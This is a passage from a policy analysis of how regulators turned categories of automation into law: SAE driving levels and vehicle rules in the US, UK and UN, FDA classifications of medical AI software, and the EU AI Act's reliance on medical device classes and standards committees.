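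Mercedes-Benz accepted the duties of level 3 for its Drive Pilot system, which Nevada and California cleared in 2023. The driver could look away, and Mercedes said it would take responsibility for the driving while the system was on. The company limited its American version to suitable freeways at up to 40 miles per hour. Tesla's product worked on far more roads but was classified at a lower level and faced lighter rules.

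The level 2 classification also limits Tesla. The company cannot tell customers to read or sleep on the way to work, or run a driverless taxi on a system that needs a driver's attention. A California law in force since 2023 prohibits carmakers from giving a partial automation system a name that would lead a reasonable person to think the car drives itself.

A driving system's level determines which automation rules apply to it, but recall powers and ordinary liability law apply at every level. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because NHTSA thought that Autopilot, a Level 2 system, might not check drivers' attention adequately. In August 2025 a Florida jury found the company one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

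### Engineers' objections and SAE's answers

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen argue that the levels create a loophole. Because the level depends on the maker's stated design, a company can test immature software on public roads, call it level 2 and avoid the rules for automated vehicles. Koopman also points out that the levels do not measure safety, so a level 4 shuttle can be dangerous and a level 1 car very safe.

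Other engineers object to the driver's role at levels 2 and 3. At level 2, a driver with almost nothing to do must stay alert for rare failures, which people are bad at. At level 3, a driver who has stopped watching must understand a traffic situation within seconds. Google was developing a product that handed control back to drivers, but gave it up after filming its own employees in 2013 and finding some of them dozing. Several companies decided to skip level 3, although the numbering makes each level look like an improvement on the last. In 2023 the heads of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed replacing the numbers with plain descriptions such as "eyes-on, hands-off".

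SAE has answered that the levels describe what the driver and the system each do, and don't imply that one level is better than another or should reach the market first. In 2019 it published a simpler chart to tell drivers that they were driving at levels 0 to 2, even with their feet off the pedals, but not at levels 3 to 5. The April 2021 edition, written with the International Organization for Standardization, named levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and was meant to clarify the difference between levels 3 and 4. It kept all six levels, and manufacturers still assign the levels of their own systems. SAE is right that it never offered the levels as law, but that does not help a regulator who has already put them in a permit rule. Closing the loophole is mainly up to regulators, who could consider what a car does on the road as well as what its manufacturer intends.

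### International rules and the British test

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, set the first binding international requirements for what the UN's announcement called "level 3" automation. It covered systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first only up to 60 kilometres per hour. The regulation describes the system's functions, so an SAE level alone does not qualify a car. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic raised a problem similar to Google's, because it requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since 2022 treats an automated system as satisfying that requirement if it meets the applicable technical rules.

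The United Kingdom's law-reform bodies, the Law Commissions, discussed the SAE levels at length but recommended a separate legal test, and Parliament adopted one in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A car passes the self-driving test if its maker designed it to travel "autonomously" and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

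Under this test, the government must authorise the vehicle rather than rely only on the maker's description of it, and a named company is then answerable for how it drives. Unlike SAE, the act divides automated cars into those that need a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take over, and those that need no one. While the system is driving, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for most driving offences, such as speeding, but still has duties such as insuring the car.

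Britain is good evidence against strong lock-in. By 2024 the SAE levels were ten years old and familiar to the whole industry, and Parliament still left them out of its test. But the British test draws nearly the same line as the one between levels 2 and 3, because both depend on whether a person has to watch the road. That may reflect SAE's influence on how everyone thinks about the subject, but a simpler explanation is that it is hard to assign responsibility without asking who was supposed to be watching. The act has had little use on the road so far, because the government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027.

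### Congress and NHTSA in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of automated vehicles yet. The House took up the first SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017 (Congressional Record, 2017), and a second version followed in 2021, but neither became law. If enacted, the third version, a January 2026 draft, would be the first federal statute to adopt SAE's levels, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

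The February text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), defines levels 3 to 5 by the April 2021 edition of J3016. It would require makers of such systems to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. At levels 4 and 5, it would forbid safety standards that require controls meant only for a human driver, provided that passengers can order the car to stop safely and can get out. This would remove by statute the obstacles that NHTSA could not remove for Google through interpretation.

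The bill would leave the testing problem in another form. Sidley points out that federal safety standards must be "stated in objective terms", while the bill's criteria are whether a system responds "appropriately" or gives "sufficient" warning. According to Sidley, the bill would also create a national crash database to replace the 2021 order. The February text covers only level 3 to 5 crashes, so level 2 crashes would drop out of federal reporting unless NHTSA kept a separate requirement for them.

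That bill has stalled. It left its subcommittee by 12 votes to 11, and Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, lists no later step. A broader vehicle safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, cleared the full committee by 48 to 1 without any major provisions on automated vehicles (Holland & Knight, 2026), but it too relies on SAE's levels. The May text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), defines a "partially automated" vehicle as level 2 and would require NHTSA to convene a working group on how to explain the difference to the public.

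Both bills would limit SAE's control over the law. If SAE revised a definition, the Transportation Secretary would have 120 days to decide whether to adopt the change, and the old wording would stay in force if the Secretary declined. SAE's private committee could therefore start a federal review, but it could not rewrite the statute or withdraw SAE's category on its own. H.R. 7390 also defines several of SAE's terms, including "dynamic driving task", which covers the moment-to-moment work of driving but not choosing a destination. So far the levels have spread through guidance, state rules and one federal order, all of which officials can change without Congress.

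A third bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, includes provisions on automated commercial vehicles and passed its committee in May. It was still not law on 18 November (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair that committee next year, has said he will not start "from scratch". All three bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

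NHTSA has begun to rewrite the standards it discussed with Google. A 2022 rule adapted the crash-protection standards to vehicles without manual controls. In 2026 the Transportation Department proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles with higher levels of automation (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*), about ten years after NHTSA told Google that the change would require a rulemaking. The standards' assumption of a human driver has been much harder to change than NHTSA's 2013 levels, because dozens of provisions and test procedures depend on it.

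*The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that in 2026 NHTSA also granted its first exemption for the commercial use of robotaxis built without steering wheels or pedals. Sidley notes that such an exemption can cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

The department's national strategy, published in September 2026, is guidance and creates no new duties. Fischer writes that it does not change the division of power, in which the federal government regulates vehicle safety and the states control licensing and traffic law. In August 2026, states were still writing their own rules for driverless trucks amid public wariness and litigation (Chenoweth 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). In the strategy, the department also promises the first federal standards for how competently an automated system drives. In September, NHTSA was still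 preparing an advance notice on these standards, which requests comments before the agency proposes a rule.

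## 2017 to 2026: individual rulings build the categories of medical AI

SAE's committee defined its full scale of driving automation before most of the products existed, but in US medicine the products came first. A company would ask the FDA to classify its software through a De Novo request, and the agency's description of that software became a category open to competitors. The FDA created one such category in July 2017 for a program that helps radiologists diagnose breast lesions, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported. Early in 2018, it created others for a stroke alert and an eye test.

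### The stroke alert

In September 2017, Viz.ai asked the FDA to classify ContaCT, software that looks for blockages in the large arteries of the brain. It analyses CT angiograms, scans that use a contrast dye to show blood vessels. The program traces the large vessels and measures how far the dye fills them. If the dye falls short of a fixed threshold of 60 millimetres, the program sends an alert and a compressed copy of the scan to a stroke specialist's phone.

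Viz.ai asked to market only the alert. The specialist had to open the full scan on a diagnostic workstation before making any decision, and the hospital's radiologists still read every scan as usual. This arrangement shaped the classification. In the decision summary, which Innolitics' *ContaCT* reproduces, the FDA found "no major risks" because the software ran alongside normal care, so a radiologist would still read any scan in which it missed a blockage.

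The evidence was fairly modest. Viz.ai ran the software on 300 existing scans from two US sites. Neuroradiologists identified a blockage in about half of them. The software detected 87.8 percent of the blockages (its sensitivity) and correctly left 89.6 percent of the other scans unflagged (its specificity).

The company could compare speed only in the 85 of 300 records that showed when a specialist was notified in ordinary care. In 44 of those, the patient had a blockage and the software detected it. The software alerted the specialist after 7.3 minutes on average, compared with 58.7 minutes in ordinary care, and it was faster in 42 of the 44 cases. The FDA acknowledged that this subset might be biased, but judged the 51-minute gap too large for bias to explain. Viz.ai did not test whether the software improved patients' recovery, so the agency relied on published research about the value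 of early treatment.

The FDA put the software in class II on 13 February 2018. The public had no formal chance to comment on the new category, but the FDA announced it in a press release.

FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) added the category to the federal regulations almost two years later. The definition covers software that analyses medical images and notifies clinicians about urgent ones. It does not mention strokes or AI. The software may not mark a location on the image or remove a case from the reading queue, and normal care must continue alongside it.

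Every product in the category also has to meet special controls. The maker must describe the software's algorithms and their limits, set its test methods in advance, and show that the software triages effectively, for example by getting urgent scans reviewed sooner. The test data must include enough cases from important groups of patients and types of equipment to measure accuracy for each. But the FDA set no minimum sensitivity or specificity.

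The broad definition turned an order about blocked arteries in the brain into a general category for urgent scans. FDA records show that the agency cleared Viz.ai's Viz ICH, which flags bleeding inside the skull, in March 2020. The agency later cleared Viz AAA, for a swollen artery in the abdomen, under the same regulation, according to its letter to the company. FDA (2023) also cleared trauma software from an Australian competitor, Annalise-AI.

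### The eye test

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness. In January 2018 an Iowa company, IDx, asked the FDA to classify IDx-DR, which analyses two photographs of each eye and reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease. Staff in a primary care clinic can take the photographs, and no eye specialist has to interpret them, so no specialist review is planned to catch cases that IDx-DR misses.

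IDx submitted stronger evidence than Viz.ai had. According to the decision summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the company enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took a more detailed set of images, which expert readers graded without seeing the software's results.

Complete results were available for 819 people. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent, and its specificity was 89.5 percent. Both figures exceeded the targets set in advance, 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity, although the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.9 percent. The analysis excluded 33 people because the software gave no usable result and another 40 because the expert readers could not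 grade their images.

The FDA granted the request in April 2018, three months after receiving it. Its special controls for the new category, "retinal diagnostic software device", reflect the greater reliance on the software. Makers must provide clinical performance data, measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera, supply a training programme and test whether it works. They must also write a protocol describing what level of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The regulation again sets no minimum accuracy, so the targets IDx had to meet did not become requirements for its competitors.

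This category took even longer to reach the regulations. FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) appeared nearly four years after the order. RegDataLab's *PIB — Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device Class II* lists later clearances for two competing products, AEYE-DS in November 2022 and EyeArt in June 2023, as well as updates of IDx-DR. According to Innolitics, AEYE-DS was cleared in 2022 to detect the same degree of the same disease as IDx-DR, in the same group of patients and with the same model of camera. Its maker avoided a De Novo request but still had to meet the special controls, including the requirement for clinical data.

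### Predicates and the growth of the list

Most AI products since 2018 have entered existing categories. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* searched the FDA's product codes for AI that triages, detects or diagnoses, and in June 2021 found four De Novo products and 44 with 510(k) clearance. A similar search a year later, in *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*, found still four De Novo products and 65 with 510(k) clearance. Neither search found a product with premarket approval, the route for class III devices.

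Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 AI devices on the FDA's list for 2024, all in class II. The FDA had authorized 159 of them through 510(k) and nine through De Novo requests. The researchers could identify the main predicate for 155 devices, which relied on 141 different predicates.

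Of those predicates, 91 were AI products and 50 were not. An AI program can therefore still enter the market as the equivalent of conventional software, but only under the looser reading of "substantially equivalent" that GAO described in 1988. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. Only four of the 141 were De Novo products, so most of the 2024 devices were at least one step removed from an original order like Viz.ai's. Each product has to match only its own predicate, so small differences from the first product in the line could add up over several steps.

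Only 14 predicates served more than one device in 2024. Almarie and colleagues see this as a sign that the lineage turns over quickly, but their sample covers a single year, so it would miss a predicate that one company cited in 2023 and another in 2024.

The study also shows why companies prefer an existing category. The median review took 151 days for a 510(k) clearance and 372 days for a De Novo order. A company that can keep its software within a definition written for another company's product, for example by not having the software mark the image, may save seven months. This difference is a plausible reason companies stay in existing categories, though the products that need a De Novo request may also be harder to review.

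The FDA's list had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, about 76 percent of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Counts for recent years keep rising because the agency waits for a device's public summary before adding it, according to FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. Almarie and colleagues used the list as it stood in May 2025 and probably missed more than a quarter of the devices for 2024, since The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* now gives 235 for that year.

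Critics who find the categories too loose point out that little is known about how the devices affect patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. He could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, and three to a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. He blames reliance on predicates, among other causes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found six randomised trials in the FDA's summaries. These figures do not show that the devices harm anyone, since a program can read scans accurately even if nobody has tested whether patients live longer. But Viz.ai's order rested on an assumed link between speed and recovery,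 and the special controls do not require later manufacturers to check it.

The FDA can also move a category to another class. In June 2018 it proposed moving software that highlights suspicious areas on mammograms and certain other images from class III to class II. It received two comments and completed the change in January 2020. In March 2026 it did the same for two types of device used in detecting melanoma (FDA, 2026). Both changes made the products easier to sell, so they faced little opposition from companies. Moving a category up to class III would be a better test of lock-in, because every maker that relied on the easier route would have a reason to object.

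### Change control plans

A company that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new clearance before selling the changed version. This burdens AI developers, who can often improve a model by retraining it on new data. The protocol in IDx-DR's special controls was an early response to this problem. It specified which algorithm changes would require a new submission, but did not approve any of them in advance.

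A predetermined change control plan lets a company make planned changes to a product without another submission to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product. For example, if the maker of a stroke alert expects to retrain its model for a new brand of scanner, the plan would specify the test scans and the accuracy the new version must reach. If the new version passed, the company could release it. The plan would not cover changing the software to diagnose tumours, because that would be a new intended use.

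The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in an April 2019 discussion paper and followed it with an action plan in 2021. Before either became formal policy, the agency was accepting such plans in decisions on individual products, as early as 2020 according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington. In December 2022 Congress amended the device law to authorise the plans expressly, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

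Here an agency practice did become law, after the FDA had tried it for about two years. Companies have been slower to use it. Almarie and colleagues found plans in only 28 of the 168 devices from 2024, and they suspect that manufacturers are unsure how to manage changing models under the FDA's new expectations. Timing probably contributed too, since most of those companies had applied before the final guidance came out.

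### Decision support that gives one answer

The FDA has also used guidance to change what counts as a "device." Its interpretation of the 21st Century Cures Act's four criteria for decision support software determines which of these products need its review.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, a program that uses a patient's symptoms and medical history to recommend one approved drug to the doctor was a device. The third criterion covers software that provides "recommendations" to a professional, and the agency took that to mean a list of options, so a program that gave a single, specific answer failed it. Covington points out that this was hard to apply, because developers seemed to need several options on the screen even where only one made clinical sense.

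On 6 January 2026, the FDA issued revised guidance that lets makers sell such a program without clearance if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. The agency used enforcement discretion, as it had for low-risk apps in 2013, and did not change its reading of the statute. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) find it unclear why the agency did not simply read the criterion more broadly.

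Risk scores changed status in the same way. In 2022 the FDA treated any software that gave a patient's risk of a specific disease as a device. The new guidance exempts some of these programs from enforcement, depending on what they predict and what data they use.

| Software for a health professional | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends one drug, where no other option is clinically appropriate | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce |
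| Predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and an established blood test | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
| Analyses a medical image | Device | Device |

The boundaries remain uncertain. Covington complains that the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". Gonzalez and Newberger ask how far ahead a heart program has to look, since the guidance treats 24 hours as too short but sets no minimum. A program also loses its exemption if it relies on genetic data with no established relevance to its recommendation.

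The fourth criterion concerns whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, and the FDA now accepts a more general account of how the software works. It recommends a summary that puts the most important information first and suits its level of detail to the user. This helps companies with complex models or trade secrets. Software for urgent decisions still fails, but the FDA now gives a better reason. In 2022 it treated urgency mainly as a problem under the third criterion, which does not mention time. In 2026 it argued under the fourth that a clinician in a hurry may be unable to check the software's reasoning.

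Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it was too strict and that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although the revised text does not specifically mention AI. Covington found no fundamental deregulation in the revision. Gonzalez and Newberger accept that the FDA had sometimes been overly conservative about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of safety, because an unvalidated risk score could mislead a doctor. Their blog post ends by inviting companies to seek their advice, so they probably have little reason to oppose deregulation.

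The FDA published the new text as final guidance without first asking for comments. Federal law requires the agency to involve the public before guidance with more than minor changes takes effect, unless it finds that this is not feasible or appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger consider these changes more than minor and call the omission unusual. The public could still comment afterwards, though Covington doubts that the agency would act on those comments before the next revision.

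### Wristbands and a withdrawn guidance

On the same day, and also without prior public comment, the FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products. These are low-risk products for purposes such as fitness, sleep or stress management, and the agency does not regulate them as medical devices.

In 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a wristband that estimates blood pressure. WHOOP presented the feature as a wellness tool, but the FDA replied that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the product was a medical device. The January 2026 guidance effectively abandons that argument. A product may now estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or even blood glucose and count as a wellness product if it does not pierce the skin, makes no claim about disease, does not replace an authorised device and does not direct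 medical treatment. If its values resemble those used in clinics, the maker must have validated them.

Gonzalez and Newberger think the warning letter had a weak legal basis and welcome the greater clarity. In their experience, small companies that asked the FDA for advice often learned that their product was a device, while large technology companies sold similar features without clearance. They also find the new text inconsistent, because a wellness product may advise users to see a doctor when a reading falls outside a suitable range but may not tell them that the reading is abnormal.

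The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device (SaMD), an IMDRF text it had adopted in December 2017. Under that guidance, which built on the IMDRF's risk table, makers were asked to show that the software's output is linked to the medical condition, that the software processes data correctly, and that the result is useful in the intended patients. The withdrawal is evidence against lock-in, because the FDA dropped an international text that it had issued under its own name about eight years earlier, and did not need a change in statute or regulation to do so. The special controls for Viz.ai's and IDx's categories require much of the same evidence, and they remain in force because they are binding regulations.

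### Chatbots and generative AI in December 2026

Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to a request, fits these categories poorly. ContaCT is used to answer one question about one kind of scan, while a general chatbot can be used to discuss a rash, a prescription and a tax return in the same conversation. By December 2026 the FDA had not published a general decision on whether such chatbots are medical devices.

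The answer therefore depends on the intended-use test. A company that sells a chatbot for general conversation and makes no medical claims has a good argument that the chatbot is not a device, even if many customers describe their symptoms to it. If the company promotes the same model to patients as a way to diagnose disease, the model becomes a device. The decision-support exclusion would not apply, because it covers only tools for professionals. Early drafts of the decision-support guidance had proposed not to regulate some software for patients, but the FDA dropped that proposal in 2022 and, as Covington notes, did not restore it in 2026.

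The FDA has settled little about generative AI for mental health. In November 2025, it consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, on the subject. The committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, then riskier versions, such as one sold without a prescription. Members wanted clinicians to stay involved and worried about how a chatbot would respond to a suicidal user. The committee's advice does not bind the FDA. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, found no guidance on such products and no second meeting on the subject by late September 2026.

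Moen, whose company makes a mental health app, also checked the FDA's list and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among its 1,614 entries. The agency has authorised some other software in this field, including Motivista, a prescription treatment for certain symptoms of schizophrenia that does not hold conversations, which it cleared in July 2026. Whether a device counts as "mental health" also depends on classification. The FDA states that none of its authorised AI devices is for a mental health use, but Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, counts six aids for diagnosing autism on the agency's list.

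A chatbot therefore faces no FDA review if its maker calls it a companion or a wellness aid and avoids claims about disease. It needs authorisation if the maker describes it as a treatment for depression, even if the conversations are the same. No generative product has yet been authorised for that purpose. This gives makers an incentive to claim less, which may leave users with less information about what the software can safely do.

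On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency presented it as the start of a "transparent process" that could become a model for other regulators (FDA, 2026). But the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The FDA's discussion paper assesses risk on two scales. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the first as how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information, to directing someone to act, to acting with or without supervision. The second is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A program that explains what a blood test measures would be near the bottom of the first scale, and one that changes a patient's insulin dose by itself would be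 at the top. The scheme resembles the IMDRF's 2014 risk table.

Covington identifies two large gaps. The paper does not explain which generative products are devices, and it does not connect the risk scales to classes I, II and III. A developer could place its chatbot on both scales and still not know whether it needs clearance.

Testing is another difficulty. The special controls for Viz.ai's category depend on the maker being able to run the software on a representative set of scans and count the errors. In a passage RAPS quotes, the FDA concedes that the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical". Instead, it asks about judging the software's competency before sale, and about accepting more uncertainty at that stage if the maker monitors the product closely afterwards. It also suggests that companies which build general-purpose models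 could voluntarily file information about them with the FDA for device makers to cite, though the device makers would remain responsible for the finished product.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA has authority over software able to perform a doctor's duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but calls for the agency to refine them, and insists that "device" should not cover tools outside the statutory definition. This demand is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the main dispute, which is over which tools fall outside that definition.

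The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients and healthcare providers took part as well as companies. The 2018 proposal to reclassify image-analysis software, which changed the legal duties of a whole group of products, drew only two comments. The comparison is not exact, because public interest in medical AI has grown a great deal since 2018. Still, the public seems to respond much more when an agency asks a broad question about a famous technology than when it moves a product code from one class to another.

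Formal policy may take years. Covington notes that the FDA's earlier work on AI also began with a discussion paper, in 2019, and that the main guidance followed years later. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. Meanwhile, the FDA is again deciding on products before it has a general rule. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a pilot under which some generative AI devices can reach patients before the agency has authorised them, with proof of safety to come later.

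## 2017 to 2026: the EU AI Act inherits device classes and relies on standards bodies

In the United States, medical software's class determines what the FDA requires of its maker. In the European Union, the class also determines whether the AI Act's main duties apply. The act relies on classes from a 2017 medical device law, which officials interpret through guidance, rather than ranking medical software by risk itself. It also relies on technical standards written by private committees.

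### Rule 11 and its guidance

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of April 2017 divides devices into four classes by intended purpose and inherent risk. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes them as class I (low risk), IIa (low to medium), IIb (medium to high) and III (high). The maker of a class I program normally declares for itself that the program meets the law. From class IIa upwards, the maker also needs an assessment from a notified body, an independent testing organisation, before it can put the CE mark on the product and sell it.

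Under Rule 11 of the MDR's classification annex, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

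The words "could cause" leave much to interpretation, since a wrong diagnosis of almost any condition might cause harm. Makers therefore consult MDCG 2019-11, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of member state representatives chaired by the Commission. The revised edition, *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), states that its views are not legally binding and do not represent the Commission's official position.

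The guidance follows the IMDRF's risk table, as RAPS notes. The result in European classes is as follows.

| What the information does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives management | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs management | IIa | IIa | IIa |

No cell is below class IIa, because Rule 11 sets that as the minimum for software that provides information used in diagnosis or treatment. A program that lists treatments for mild hay fever is in the IMDRF's lowest category, but in Europe a notified body must assess it. *Explaining MDCG 2019-11*, published by Greenlight Guru, which sells software to device makers, concludes that nearly all medical software will be at least class IIa. Much of it was in class I under the directive that the MDR replaced.

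It is still unclear which programs remain in class I. The 2019 guidance gave the example of an app that calculates a user's fertile days to help her conceive, and the June 2025 revision added another. Some consultants welcomed the addition as a clarification, but OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11 (Class I), 2025-6 (AI Act), Free Q&A* says the class I situation was a "mess" from 2020 to 2022 and still is. The 2019 text also left the terms "serious deterioration" and "surgical intervention" to later guidance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations*. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found no substantive changes in the revision, although it refined the scope to include AI.

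As in the United States, the outcome depends almost entirely on what the maker claims the software does, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026).

### How a device class makes AI "high-risk"

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

1. The system is itself a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the act's Annex I, or its maker intends it as a safety component of such a product.
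2. That product law requires a third party to assess the product before it goes on the market.

The software must also fit the act's definition of an AI system, but its size and the computing power used to train it don't matter here. The act's compute threshold applies only to general-purpose models. A separate route, Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants.

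Suppose a company sells family doctors a program that analyses photographs of acne and recommends a treatment. Rule 11 puts the program in class IIa because the doctor uses the recommendation to decide on therapy, and acne is not serious enough to move it higher. The program is itself a medical device, and the MDR is on the Annex I list, so it meets the first condition. Class IIa requires a notified body, so the program also meets the second condition and is therefore high-risk.

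Under the act's current timetable, the resulting duties will apply to the company from August 2028. It will have to manage risks throughout the program's life and train the model on relevant and sufficiently representative data. It must keep technical documentation and logs, tell clinics how to use the program, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. It must also have a quality management system, monitor the program after the sale, and report serious incidents. The notified body will check the technical requirements as part of the device assessment.

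If the MDCG issued new guidance that treated acne advice as class I software, as it did the fertility app, the company would no longer need a notified body. The second condition would then fail, and the program would stop being high-risk. The company would no longer have any of the listed duties, even though the program was the same and Parliament had not voted. Such guidance would fit poorly with Rule 11's wording, and a court could reject it, but until then most companies would probably follow it.

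Moving software between the higher classes would not change the AI Act duties that apply to it. The guidance puts software that diagnoses acute stroke from scans, as a basis for treatment, in class III. If the MDCG moved it to class IIb, the notified body's review would become lighter, but the AI Act duties would stay the same because both classes need a third-party assessment. The important boundary for the AI Act is between class I and class IIa, which is also the one consultants find hardest to apply.

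### Who writes the standards

The act states its technical requirements in general terms. It requires "sufficiently representative" training data, for example, but does not specify how many photographs of dark skin the acne program needs. EU product law leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that a product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise.

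Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a company can prove compliance in another way. The presumption works much like a safe harbour because other ways are usually slower and riskier, particularly for a small firm whose notified body has never seen the alternative method.

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) writes the AI standards. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, set it up in 2021, and Danish Standards runs its secretariat. The Commission's 2023 request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

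The committee's work can also save some manufacturers from an outside assessment. Toy makers, for example, can check their own products if they apply harmonised toy standards in full. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets the maker of a toy with high-risk AI keep this option only if it also applies standards that cover all the act's technical requirements, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place. Otherwise, the toy maker has to pay for a third-party assessment. Makers of medical software in class IIa or above need a notified body whether or not they apply such standards.

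In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 percent of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies. Large firms can pay employees to attend meetings for years, which few charities or patient groups can afford. A head count is a crude measure of influence, since one experienced drafter may matter more than ten people who rarely speak.

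In 2021, when the act was still a proposal, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making despite having little experience with fundamental rights. An engineering committee can reasonably decide how to measure a model's error rate, but whether it is acceptable for the acne program to make more errors on dark skin than on light skin is a political question, and voters cannot remove the committee's members.

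The standards bodies reply that their procedure is open and rests on consensus. Experts take part through national delegations, and the national bodies, rather than companies, vote on the drafts. EU law also provides funding for organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms in standard-setting. This is a fair answer to the charge that companies control the vote, but it is weaker on access, because companies fill many places in the national delegations, and the publicly funded organisations can give opinions but cannot vote on the final text.

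Legal access to the finished standards has improved. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have disclosed harmonised standards on toy safety to two non-profit groups, because such standards form part of EU law. Standards bodies traditionally sell these texts, so the ruling threatens part of their income.

### Late standards delay the law

The Commission had asked for the AI standards by April 2025, and JTC 21 missed the deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the work. The measures allowed a standard to be published after a successful vote on the public draft, without the formal vote that normally follows. This saves months but removes a stage at which national bodies could object.

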